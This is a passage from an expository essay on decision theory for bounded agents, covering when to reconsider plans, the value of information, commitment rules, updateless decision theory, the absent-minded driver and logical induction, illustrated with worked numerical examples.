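A designer who doesn't know how fast the world will change cannot choose the right degree of commitment in advance. Schut and Wooldridge therefore gave a third agent a rule for choosing as it goes. They took the idea from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treat thinking as one more action. At each moment the agent either continues its current plan or stops to deliberate, whichever has the higher estimated value. The value of deliberating is the expected improvement in the next action minus the value lost through the delay.

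For the Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge simplified this to one comparison. The agent keeps moving as long as

$$\text{distance to its chosen hole} < \frac{\text{average distance to a square on the grid}}{\text{estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated}}.$$

The right-hand side is a rough estimate of the distance to the nearest new hole. Suppose the average distance is 10 squares. An agent with 5 squares to go will reconsider once it estimates that more than two new holes have appeared. With 2 squares to go, it will wait until it estimates more than five. The agent therefore becomes more committed as it gets closer to its goal, without needing a separate rule for this.

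When planning took no time, this adaptive agent beat both the others at every speed. As planning took longer, its effectiveness came close to the bold agent's, but it made far fewer moves. It also reconsidered *more* often. Schut and Wooldridge attribute this to more happening in the world during a long planning period, which makes it attractive to replan sooner. But a long planning period is also a reason to plan less often. Their general theory subtracts the cost of time, whereas the comparison they used in the Tileworld has no term for it, which may be part of why the agent lost its advantage.

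Deciding whether to think also takes computation. Calculating the exact value of thinking would usually be harder than solving the original problem. Schut and Wooldridge reduce this computation by telling their agent in advance how often holes appear and having it consider only one round of deliberation at a time. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, instead train an agent on many similar problems beforehand so that it can decide quickly on a new one. The agent learns when to plan, where to plan and which settings to give its planning program. In one of their illustrations, a robot crossing a radioactive building should stop to plan where the radiation is low, then cross the dangerous areas without stopping. A robot that cannot open doors may do better to go and check whether a door is open before planning a route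 through it. Budd and colleagues report that their method outperformed the existing methods they compared it with on two families of problems. Their method assumes that the planning program has an accurate model of the environment.

### Free information and charged computation

If thinking cost nothing, there would be no reason to be bold. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general result of this kind in 1967, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. An agent that can make a free observation before choosing will, on its own probabilities, expect to do at least as well as if it chose straight away. In the notation used earlier for the skipper and her barometer,

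$$\sum_o P(o)\,\max_a E[u(a)\mid o] \;\ge\; \max_a E[u(a)].$$

An agent that looks before acting can pick the best action $a$ for each observation $o$, instead of one action for all of them. It can still take the action it would have chosen without looking, so looking first cannot lower its expected utility, and will raise it if some possible observation would lead to a better choice.

The skipper averages 1.8 if she looks at the barometer before choosing. Without looking, her best option is to stay in port for 0, so the reading is worth 1.8 to her. The theorem assumes that she updates in the standard way on what she sees, and that no one else acts differently because they expect her to look.

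It also assumes that looking, and working out what to do with the result, don't reduce her payoff. Suppose her barometer breaks and the harbour office gives her a page of raw pressure figures instead. She can work out from them whether the pressure is steady or falling, but the arithmetic takes an hour. The figures contain the same information however much the lost hour reduces her payoff, but whether she should use them depends on the size of that reduction. If it is 1, she should do the arithmetic, because she still expects to come out 0.8 ahead. If it is 2.5, doing the arithmetic gives her an expected payoff of −0.7, so she should stay in port without doing it.

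Having the page does her no harm as long as ignoring it takes no effort. But if the effort of identifying the page and putting it aside lowers her utility by even 0.1, she ends up at −0.1 instead of the 0 she would have had without it. The inequality then fails for receiving information as well as for using it.

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass developed a decision theory for such cases in *I Don't Want to Think About It Now* (2010). The agent chooses between programs rather than actions, and its utility depends on both what the program does and the resources it uses to run. In one example, someone asks the agent whether a long odd number is prime. A right answer earns \$2, a wrong one costs \$1,000, and declining to answer earns \$1. An agent that computes for free will always answer, but one for which the test costs more than \$1 should decline, even though it has had everything it needs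 to answer correctly from the start.

Halpern and Pass use the theory to explain why people tend to stay with what they have. Someone with a reasonable pension plan may suspect that another would be better, but comparing them would take a weekend. If she keeps her plan because the likely gain is worth less than the weekend, her choice does not show that she thinks the plan is best. She is in the same position as the repair robot that uses the tube it brought.

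This also limits what an observer can conclude when an agent keeps or drops an old plan. *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* describes Good's distinction between ordinary and "type II" rationality. A type II agent maximises expected utility after taking into account the resources used in deliberation. An agent can be rational in this sense and still act in ways it would reject after thinking longer. Halpern and Pass's theory has a gap here, because it counts the resources used to run a program but not those used to find the best one. That search still has to be done by the agent, by its designer or through a long period of training.

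### How much discretion to leave a tempted self

So far the earlier and later selves have wanted the same things, and the earlier self's only reason to discourage reconsideration was that it takes time. If the earlier self also expects the later self to be tempted, it has a reason to remove some options, but it may then lose the benefit of what the later self learns.

Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos studied this problem in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006). A person has an income to divide between spending $c$ now and saving $k$ for later. How much she needs to spend depends on a number $\theta$, which is high if, say, she falls ill. The earlier self knows only the probabilities of different values of $\theta$, and the later self will know the actual value. The earlier self judges each division by

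$$\theta U(c) + W(k),$$

where $U$ and $W$ give the value of spending and of saving. The later self judges it by

$$\theta U(c) + \beta W(k),$$

where $\beta$ is at most 1 and measures how much weight the future keeps once temptation sets in. The earlier self cannot check how great the need is. All it can do is choose in advance which divisions of the income to allow.

With $\beta = 1$ there is no temptation, so the earlier self should allow everything. If it already knew $\theta$, it should allow only the division it thinks best. For cases with both temptation and uncertainty about $\theta$, Amador, Werning and Angeletos proved that the best set of options always includes a minimum level of savings. Suppose income is \$100, $\theta$ is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5, and $U$ and $W$ are both logarithms. The earlier self would then like to spend $100\,\theta/(1+\theta)$ dollars,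 which is never more than \$60. With $\beta = 0.8$, the later self would like to spend $100\,\theta/(\theta+0.8)$ dollars, which can be as much as about \$65. The earlier self therefore loses nothing by requiring at least \$40 in savings, because it would never want to spend more than \$60.

The earlier self should go further and set the limit at \$55.56. The later self will hit this limit whenever $\theta$ is above 1. The average $\theta$ in those cases is 1.25, and \$55.56 is what the earlier self would choose to spend if $\theta$ were 1.25. Some people with a genuine need, such as a $\theta$ of 1.4, will have to spend about \$3 less than the earlier self would have wanted. The later self still overspends when its spending is below the limit. At a $\theta$ of 0.75, for example, it spends about \$48, although the earlier self would have preferred \$43.

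The stronger the temptation, the less freedom the best rule leaves. These figures are for the same example:

| Weight on the future, $\beta$ | Minimum savings | How often the later self chooses freely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None needed | Always |
| 0.9 | \$42 | 73% of the time |
| 0.8 | \$44 | 50% |
| 0.65 | \$47 | 22% |
| 0.5 | \$50 | Never |

Letting the later self choose freely can still be better than fixing its spending in advance. At $\beta = 0.8$, an unrestricted later self achieves 44% of the improvement that perfectly adjusted spending would bring over a fixed \$50. With the minimum-savings rule, it achieves 67%.

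A minimum is not always the whole of the best rule. Write $F(\theta)$ for the probability that the need is no greater than $\theta$, and $f(\theta)$ for the corresponding density. Let $\theta_p$ be the need at which the limit starts to bind, which is 1 in the example with $\beta = 0.8$. The minimum-savings rule is optimal exactly when

$$F(\theta) + (1-\beta)\,\theta f(\theta)$$

never decreases as $\theta$ rises to $\theta_p$. In the example $f$ is constant, so both terms rise and the condition holds. It can fail if $f$ drops steeply, so that slightly greater needs are much rarer. The earlier self can then do better by also forbidding some moderate amounts of spending. This pushes the many people with smaller needs down to a lower amount, at the price of letting the few with greater needs jump to a higher one.

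The agents in this model are tempted, but they have no computational limits. The later self knows its need exactly and works out its preferred division without effort, and the earlier self can calculate the best rule. For bounded agents too, the best rule depends on how the later self errs. A one-sided limit works here because the earlier self knows which way the later self will err. A later self that merely calculates badly may save too much as often as too little. A minimum would then correct only half of its mistakes and would also block some of its good decisions.

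Some limits on computation lead to errors in a known direction. A chess player who tends to overlook the opponent's best defence will overrate his own attacks. Before the game, he might sensibly resolve never to sacrifice a queen unless he can see a forced win, while leaving himself free to choose among quieter moves. He will miss a few brilliant sacrifices by following this rule. A player whose miscalculations favour attack and defence equally doesn't have this reason to restrict himself, and if he can see more of the game at move 20 than he could before it began, he has good reason to wait until then to decide.

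## Choosing a whole policy from the prior

The chess player can wait until move 20 to decide because nobody pays him before the game for what he will decide then. Waiting can leave an agent worse off when somebody else acts on a forecast of the decision, as the house-builders did on the floodplain. The counterfactual mugging reduces that situation to one coin toss and one payment. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced it in March 2009.

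*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives the following version. A being called Omega, who can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for \$10. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have handed over the \$10 on heads, and pays it \$100 if so and nothing if not. The agent knows all of this.

Suppose the coin has landed heads. Paying now costs \$10 and brings nothing back. Judged from the prior, however, a policy of paying is worth

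$$0.5 \times (-10) + 0.5 \times 100 = 45$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

In the skipper and barometer example, planning ahead and deciding on the spot gave the same answer because each action appeared in only one term of the sum. Here the response to heads appears in both terms, because it also determines what the agent receives on tails. An agent that updates on heads drops the tails term, which contained the whole gain.

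An agent that follows either of the two best-known decision theories will refuse to pay. *Evidential decision theory* treats the agent's own action as evidence about the world, while *causal decision theory* counts only what the action brings about. Once an agent following either theory knows that the coin landed heads, it sees only a \$10 loss from paying. The LessWrong wiki's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both agents would see the value of agreeing if asked before the toss. At that point, either would give up to \$45 for a device that forced it to pay. The agent is in the same position as the man who wanted a timer on his chess connection, except that no temptation is involved. But the device is no use to an agent that first hears of the game when Omega comes to collect.

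Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability $\alpha$, whichever policy the agent has. Paying is then worth $100\alpha/2 - 5$ and refusing is worth $100(1-\alpha)/2$, so paying is better whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.55.

An agent that pays is *updateless* because it follows the policy that is best under its prior, regardless of what it has since learned about which situation is real. An *updateful* agent first revises its beliefs and then picks the action that is best under the revised beliefs.

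### Two rules for acting on the prior

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed a decision rule with no separate updating step, which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai treats the agent as a program that takes in all its memories and observations and returns an action, and the world as a larger program that runs the agent, perhaps in several places.

In Dai's version of the mugging, the agent starts with \$100. One branch of the world program runs the agent on the input "heads" and takes the \$100 if the agent agrees to give it. The other branch runs Omega's prediction of what the agent would do on "heads" and adds \$10,000 if Omega predicts that the agent would give. When the agent receives "heads", it considers each possible output and works out how the entire program would run, including the branch it is not in. If the prediction is always right,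 giving leaves the agent with nothing on heads and \$10,100 on tails, an average of \$5,050. Refusing leaves it with \$100 either way.

In symbols close to those that Demski and colleagues use, with $P$ for the prior, this rule is

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a}\; E_P[\,u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\,].$$

For the present observation $o$, the updateless agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected utility, supposing only that it responds to $o$ with $a$. Unlike an updateful evidential agent, it does not also condition on having seen $o$, so the expected utility still includes the worlds in which it sees something else.

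Dai soon found cases that this rule, now called UDT 1.0, gets wrong. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that it is choosing for the second time, and asks again. The agent gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. It knows these payoffs throughout.

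Pressing green twice is best. But being asked the first time and being asked the second time are different observations, and UDT 1.0 optimises its response to one while treating its response to the other as uncertain. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability $q$ to its pressing green on the other occasion, regardless of what it does on this one. Green is then worth $10q$ and red is worth $5(1-q)$, so the agent presses red if $q$ is below one third. It has the same kind of doubt on the other occasion, so it presses red again. It ends up with \$5, having correctly predicted that it was unlikely to press green. If the experimenter doesn't say which occasion it is, the agent makes the same observation both times, so UDT 1.0 chooses a single response for both and picks green.

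In 2010 Dai corrected the fault with a second rule, UDT 1.1, which chooses all the responses together:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; E_P[\,u \mid \pi^* = \pi\,].$$

The agent compares four policies for the buttons and finds that green-green is worth \$10, red-red \$5, and the other two nothing. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the procedure that follows from this rule. The agent calculates the best mapping from inputs to outputs once, without using any input, and then only looks up the output for each input it receives.

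A bounded agent usually cannot write out this complete policy. The skipper could fill in her table one entry at a time only because the terms of the sum were separate. If a predictor looks at her responses to many logs and pays her according to the combination, the entries depend on one another and she may have to compare combinations of them. Under UDT 1.0, she compares only two actions each morning, but she must have some belief about how she would respond to the logs she hasn't seen.

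Demski and colleagues prefer UDT 1.0 for this reason. They consider it unrealistic for a powerful agent to settle every response in one computation, because real agents have to do new work when they meet a situation. But they must assume there are no traps like the buttons in order to prove that an agent following UDT 1.0 would not want to rewrite itself. Everitt and colleagues found a similar split in evidential decision theory. When an agent acts repeatedly, the theory has two versions, one that treats the agent's next action as the evidence and one that treats its entire policy as the evidence.

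### The absent-minded driver

An agent's plan can conflict with what it prefers when the time comes to act, even if no predictor is involved and its tastes don't change. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man sitting in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. To get home he has to take the second exit from the highway, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he misses both, he will spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The two exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

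He therefore cannot plan to exit at the second junction, because any instruction he gives himself applies to both. Always exiting brings 0 and always continuing brings 1. He does better if he can randomise afresh at each junction. If he continues with probability $p$, he gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and reaches the motel with probability $p^2$, so the plan is worth

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

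This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3.

He sets off with that plan and comes to a junction. Of every 100 trips, all 100 reach the first junction and about 67 reach the second, so he gives probability 0.6 to being at the first. Now he reconsiders, choosing a new $p$ for this junction and any that follows. By his present beliefs it is worth

$$0.6\,(4p - 3p^2) + 0.4\,(p + 4(1-p)),$$

which is highest at $p = 1/3$. The new plan appears to be worth 1.8, against 1.6 for the old one. Yet he wants the same things as before, and he knew in the bar that he would come to a junction.

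If he acts on this reasoning at every junction, he will average only 1, the same as if he never exited. He would then revise again, because a driver who continues with probability 1/3 should assign probability 0.75 to being at the first junction, and on those beliefs he prefers to continue with probability 1/2. If he keeps revising, he approaches 4/9, the one value at which reconsidering leaves the plan unchanged. Evaluated from the bar, that plan is worth about 1.19, so a driver who insists on a plan he would not revise in this way expects less than the 4/3 he could have had.

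Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations in the bar and on the road do differ, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. Their main point is that a driver at one junction can decide only what he does at that junction, though he knows that he reasons the same way at both.

The effect on the numbers is striking. Hold the other junction at the planned 2/3 and let $r$ be the probability of continuing at this one. If he is at the first junction, continuing is worth $\tfrac23 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times 4 = 2$ and exiting is worth 0. If he is at the second, continuing is worth 1 and exiting 4. His expected payoff is then

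$$0.6 \times 2r + 0.4\,(4 - 3r) = 1.6,$$

whatever $r$ is. He has no reason to depart from the plan. (He does now value the trip at 1.6, having valued it at 4/3 in the bar. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry observe that absent-mindedness can change probabilities even when no new information arrives.)

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, accepted this as one possible way to model the driver but saw no reason to think it was the only one. They asked why he should treat a change of mind as a single event that tells him nothing about what he will do later in identical circumstances. They were equally doubtful about a proposal by Itzhak Gilboa, who treats the driver as two agents, each taking the other's behaviour as given. Gilboa's game has a second equilibrium in which one agent exits and the other continues, for an average payoff of 2.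 The driver cannot achieve this because he cannot give his two selves different instructions.

An updateless driver avoids the argument about beliefs because he never needs to work out which junction he is probably at. "I am at a junction" is a single observation, so under both of Dai's rules he picks $p = 2/3$ from the prior. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that the two decisions are linked simply because his memory is imperfect.

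The example also applies to agents that don't forget. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a driver might remember each junction perfectly and still be unable to infer that this is the seventeenth. An organisation may also have to give one simple instruction to many employees who act at different times. Such agents can choose their policy from the prior, but finding the best one may be hard. The driver has only one probability to set, and school calculus is enough to find the best value. With several kinds of indistinguishable situation, the agent has to maximise a polynomial in several variables, and no known method for doing this is always fast.

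### Acting as if one had updated

An updateless agent still responds to what it sees, because its policy can specify a different action for each observation. The agent often does exactly what an updateful agent would do.

Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls, drawn one at a time. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The agent looks for the function from past draws to stated probabilities that has the highest average score over all possible orders of the balls. The best function gives the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. After two reds it gives 3/8, the same as if the agent had started from 1/2 and updated after each draw. Dai's rule gets this answer without discarding any possibilities and rescaling the rest. The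 calculation still includes the orders that don't start with two reds, but they don't affect the answer, because the agent's prediction after two reds doesn't change its score in those orders.

A variant of the mugging with a biased coin shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose Omega picks at random between two coins, one that lands heads 95% of the time and one that lands heads 5% of the time. The agent sees which coin it is before the toss. On heads Omega asks for \$10 as before. On tails it might make its prediction in either of two ways. It might consider only what the agent would have done on heads having seen this coin. Or it might average over both coins, paying \$50 for each of them on which the agent would have given the money. These are the values of the four policies, judged before Omega picks a coin:

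| Policy | Omega considers only the coin the agent saw | Omega averages over both coins |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay | \$0 | \$0 |
| Pay only with the 5% coin | \$47.25 | \$24.75 |
| Pay only with the 95% coin | −\$2.25 | \$20.25 |
| Always pay | \$45.00 | \$45.00 |

If Omega considers only the coin the agent saw, the best policy is to refuse with the 95% coin. In general, let $h$ be the probability of heads given the evidence. What the agent does after one piece of evidence then has no effect on its payoff after any other, so it should pay if

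$$100(1-h) > 10h,$$

or in other words if $h$ is below 10/11, about 0.91. An agent that had updated on the coin's bias, but not on the result of the toss, would follow the same rule.

If Omega averages, the agent should pay even with the 95% coin. Paying costs it \$10 in the 47.5% of cases where Omega picks that coin and it lands heads, an average of \$4.75. It also adds \$50 to Omega's payment whenever either coin lands tails, which happens half the time, for an average gain of \$25. By the agent's prior, paying is best however strongly the evidence points to heads. With a prior chance of tails of one half, and each piece of evidence weighted by its prior probability, the gain is always at least five times the cost.

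An updateless agent and an updateful one behave differently only when the response to one observation affects the payoff after a different one, so an observer cannot always tell them apart.

### A program that chooses among policies

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small program that chooses policies and tested it against a predictor. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. When an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to several hypotheses, it keeps them all without weights and picks the policy with the best worst case. When it observes something, its update rule also records the value assigned to the branches it has ruled out, to keep later evaluations consistent with the original one.

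The predictor problem was *Newcomb's problem*, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one. In this version, the transparent box always holds \$1. The opaque box holds \$10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The prediction comes before the choice, so the contents are already fixed when the agent chooses. A causal agent therefore takes both boxes, because this always brings \$1 more than taking the opaque box alone.

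Aryal and colleagues let their program choose a probability $p$ of taking only the opaque box, from a finite list of candidates. The predictor reads this policy, and its accuracy is $\alpha$. The average reward is

$$10\,[\,p(2\alpha - 1) + 1 - \alpha\,] + (1 - p).$$

This rises with $p$ when $\alpha$ is above 0.55 and falls when it is below. The threshold is the same as in the counterfactual mugging because the prize is again ten times the sacrifice. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program consistently chose the best policy at each level of accuracy. Aryal and colleagues say it also did so in two other predictor problems, *Death in Damascus* and a coordination game, but give no figures for them.

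The result is modest. Aryal and colleagues gave the program the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn and only had to calculate the formula above for each candidate and choose the one with the highest value. Newcomb's problem also contains no observation that could give the agent a reason to abandon its plan, so the program did not need the record of ruled-out branches. The counterfactual mugging would have tested that record, but Aryal and colleagues do not report trying it.

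### Judging the policy or the action

Someone who refuses Omega can accept this arithmetic and agree that it would have been worth \$45 to be the sort of agent who pays. But the coin has landed heads, and she now has to decide whether to give away \$10. On this view, updateless theories are about which policy is best to have and updateful theories are about which action is best to take, so they do not really disagree.

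Her case is vivid in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The agent can see whether the million dollars is there, and whatever it sees, taking both boxes brings \$1,000 more. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls taking both boxes rational, while granting that almost everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up with a million. He is criticising a proposal to measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent. If he is right, a predictor can reward irrationality, so we can't infer how to choose from the wealth of those it rewards.

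Defenders of updateless choice answer that she has described only one moment of the decision problem. A set of beliefs and a list of actions leave out how the agent came to be in that position, and in particular whether anyone examined its way of deciding beforehand. To compare two ways of deciding, one should average the payoff of each over every branch of the complete problem. On this measure, agents that pay Omega average \$45 and agents that refuse average nothing. A comparison that starts after heads leaves out the branch in which payers gain.

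She can reply that the branch really is gone, and that she didn't remove it to win an argument. Averaging over the complete problem is the right test for a designer who doesn't yet know how the coin will land. The dispute is over whether it is also the right test for the agent standing in front of Omega, so pointing to the average can't settle it.

What matters, I would say the defenders' best argument suggests, is whom the agent is choosing for.

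Demski and colleagues compare updateless choice to maximising total welfare across one's possible selves, where the self who sees heads gives up \$10 so that the self who sees tails can have \$100. If both selves share a goal, a rule under which the first refuses makes them work against each other. But a person may care only about money in the world that turns out to be real. Once she has seen heads, the tails self's \$100 is worth nothing to her, so refusing does not work against a shared goal.

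Another argument against refusing is that, before the toss, the refuser would choose to become someone who pays. This argument does not depend on sympathy for a self who never existed. Demski and colleagues hold that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one. In 2004, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne offered a defence that would cover the refuser. They argued that a rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) showed that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and concluded that it should be rejected. The defence is also least helpful to a bounded agent, which cannot bind itself in advance for games it has never thought of.

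A forum post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, suggests keeping the updateless recommendations but explaining them by something outside decision theory, something like cooperation with one's past self. This makes paying easier to accept. It also invites the objection philosophers raised against resolute choice, because an ordinary updateful agent that valued cooperating with its past self would pay too.

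An updateful agent can choose using its present beliefs (and, if it follows causal decision theory, a view of what causes what). An updateless agent also needs a prior, which its situation does not supply, and defenders of updateless choice concede that this is a drawback. Under McAllister's definition, whoever specifies the agent must also specify the function that gives it probabilities for how the world would run under each policy.

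Two agents can therefore have the same current beliefs and goals and still treat Omega differently. Suppose Omega tossed the coin yesterday and both agents read the result in this morning's newspaper. An agent that judges policies by yesterday's beliefs will pay, but one that judges them by its beliefs after reading the result will refuse, because its prior already gives heads probability 1. Dai's rules do not determine which beliefs to use. The prior also has to cover games the agent is not playing. If it gives equal weight to a second being who tosses a coin in the same way but pays \$100 to agents that would have *refused* Omega, the expected gain from paying Omega disappears and only the cost is left.

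A bounded agent's prior must also specify which mathematical facts the agent counts as known. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that would supply probabilities for unproved statements, and left open how it would work. If Omega uses the parity of a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, an agent whose prior already contains that digit has no reason to pay.

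## How reasoning alone changes an agent's plans

Suppose Omega stops tossing coins and uses the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi instead. An even digit counts as heads, so Omega asks the agent for \$10. An odd digit counts as tails, so Omega gives the agent \$100 if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows these rules and how to compute pi, but it has not computed that digit. For this agent, the digit is a *logical coin*, a mathematical fact that can stand in for a coin toss because the agent hasn't worked it out yet.

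The agent has no reason to think odd or even more likely, so it calculates that a policy of paying has an expected value of +\$45, just as it did with the real coin. It then runs a standard algorithm for pi on its own processor. If the answer is even, the agent now knows that paying can only cost it \$10, and that the branch in which it would have collected \$100 was never possible.

The agent has observed nothing in the meantime. Its earlier and later selves have the same goals and the same evidence, yet the earlier one would give up to \$45 for a device that forced it to pay, and the later one would give up to \$10 to be rid of the device. As with the skipper's sum about the tide, an ordinary policy has no separate entry for the result, because the agent's observations are the same before and after the calculation. (If the agent had used a pocket calculator, the number on the display would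 count as an observation, but one that the agent could have worked out for itself.)

An ideal Bayesian agent never has this conflict, and *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a short argument why. Let $\phi$ be the claim that the digit is even, and suppose $\phi$ is true. Then "if 1 + 1 = 2, then $\phi$" is also true, as a matter of arithmetic. By the laws of probability, a claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so the agent must be at least as sure of $\phi$ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. It therefore rates paying at −\$10 from the beginning, and its later self agrees. A bounded agent can have the conflict only because it gives $\phi$ a probability of one half, which violates the standard theory.

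Someone who refuses to pay after a real coin toss can say that the other branch is gone, while someone who has computed the digit can say that it never existed. But her earlier self could not have used this second argument, because before the calculation she could not tell the logical coin from a real one. Whether the earlier self's expected gain of \$45 should carry any weight depends on what it means to have assigned the digit a probability of one half, and that requires a theory of how to assign probabilities to facts one has not computed.

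### Beliefs as prices in a market

Garrabrant and his co-authors proposed such a theory, called *logical induction*. They imagine a market with a share for every sentence of a formal language. A share in "the 87,653rd digit of pi is even" is worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner publishes a price for each share and must buy or sell at that price. If the price is 50 cents, the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 50%.

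A slow process of deduction runs alongside the market and adds proved theorems to a list. On day $n$, for example, the list might contain every theorem of ordinary arithmetic that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. The aim is for the market to give high prices to provable sentences and low prices to refutable ones before the process proves or refutes them.

A *trader* is a program that places orders each day based on the history of prices. Suppose a trader buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one in Goldbach's conjecture (an unproved claim about prime numbers) at 98 cents. It has spent a net \$2.47. Once "1 + 1 = 2" is on the list of theorems, its four shares are worth \$4 and it owes nothing on the three it sold. It owes \$1 on the conjecture if that is true and nothing if it is false, so it is ahead by either \$0.53 or \$1.53.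 These are its *plausible* net worths, the ones that the theorems on the list have not yet ruled out.

A trader *exploits* the market if its plausible net worth never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is added to the list on day 10, the trader has never had more than \$5 at risk. By day 100 it has spent \$50 on shares worth \$100, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that.

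The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can exploit its prices. An efficient trader is one whose computing time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Without this restriction, no reasoner could meet the criterion, since a trader with unlimited time could compute any digit of pi before the reasoner did and bet on it. The criterion weakens the requirement in a traditional argument for probability theory, that a rational agent should never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. In that argument, the bookmaker offering the bets is assumed to know every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs. Demski and colleagues describe the weaker aim as a set of beliefs that is not *easily* exploited in this way.

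Traders must also respond smoothly to prices, so that a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale. Otherwise a sentence such as "this sentence is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents" would leave the market with no workable price, because traders would buy heavily at 49 cents and sell heavily at 50. With smooth trading, there is a price in between at which they do neither. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to construct an algorithm that finds suitable prices for any such list of theorems.

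Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using these prices when one program has to decide whether to cooperate with another. The first program might be unable to prove in time what the second will do, but it could still act on the price of "the other program cooperates" and revise that price as more theorems appear.

### What the prices guarantee, and when

Many good properties follow from the criterion, and the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed. Suppose the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one, making at least 20 cents a share each time at little risk. No efficient trader can do this forever, so every price must settle. The settled prices obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at \$1 and every refutable sentence at zero.

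An inductor can also learn a pattern long before it can check the individual cases. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. Running the program on a particular input would prove it for that input, but might take centuries. The inductor still learns to price "on input $n$ the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" at close to \$1 by day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the others.

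For digits of pi that no efficient method can predict, the inductor learns to price claims by their frequency, at about 10 cents for "this digit is a 7" and about 50 cents for "this digit is even". When the calculation finishes, each price moves to zero or \$1. The theory thus reproduces both sides of the conflict over Omega's \$10, one before the calculation and one after.

All of these guarantees concern what happens eventually.

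| What an inductor's prices eventually do | What can still happen on a given day |
|---|---|
| Every theorem approaches \$1 | A simple theorem costs 5 cents |
| Sentences of which exactly one is true have prices that add up to about \$1 | Two sentences that contradict each other both cost \$1 |
| Each possible value of an unpredictable digit costs about 10 cents | "The digit is a 9" costs 95 cents for no reason |

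One theorem makes this limitation explicit. A logical inductor remains a logical inductor even if its prices are changed arbitrarily on a finite number of days, so its prices could, for example, all be zero on day 23. The theorems also don't establish how long the good behaviour takes to arrive. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

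No theorem guarantees that the price of "the 87,653rd digit is even" will be near 50 cents on the day Omega calls. The result about unpredictable digits applies only far enough along a sequence of similar sentences, and it gives no bound on how far.

It may also be hard to tell sensible prices from foolish ones by looking at their record. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences arranged in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on. The sentences in each block are all true if one distant digit of pi is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner that cannot predict the digits should price each sentence at 50 cents. But if the digit for a block of a billion is even, all billion sentences it priced at 50 cents turn out to be true. A later self reviewing this record might conclude that its earlier self had been badly biased, although no efficient method could have done better.

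### A prior from before the agent had thought

To act updatelessly on a logical coin, an agent would use the method from the counterfactual mugging. It would pick a day, treat that day's prices as its prior, and follow the policy that is best under that prior. *Embedded Agency* calls this project *logical updatelessness* and lists it among the major open problems of decision theory.

The recipe works best when the prior predates anything that might divide the agent's possible selves, which suggests using an inductor's earliest prices. But those prices are almost arbitrary. The criterion allows "the digit is even" to start at 2 cents, which makes a policy of paying Omega worth \$97.80, or at 95 cents, which makes it worth −\$4.50.

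The same prices also cover everything else the agent might reason about. Suppose a skipper works out at noon that the tide is too low for her boat. If she judges her options by what she believed at dawn, before calculating, the calculation doesn't help her. If her policy lets her respond to the calculation, her dawn beliefs still determine how much she should trust it, and at dawn she may have had no sensible view about that.

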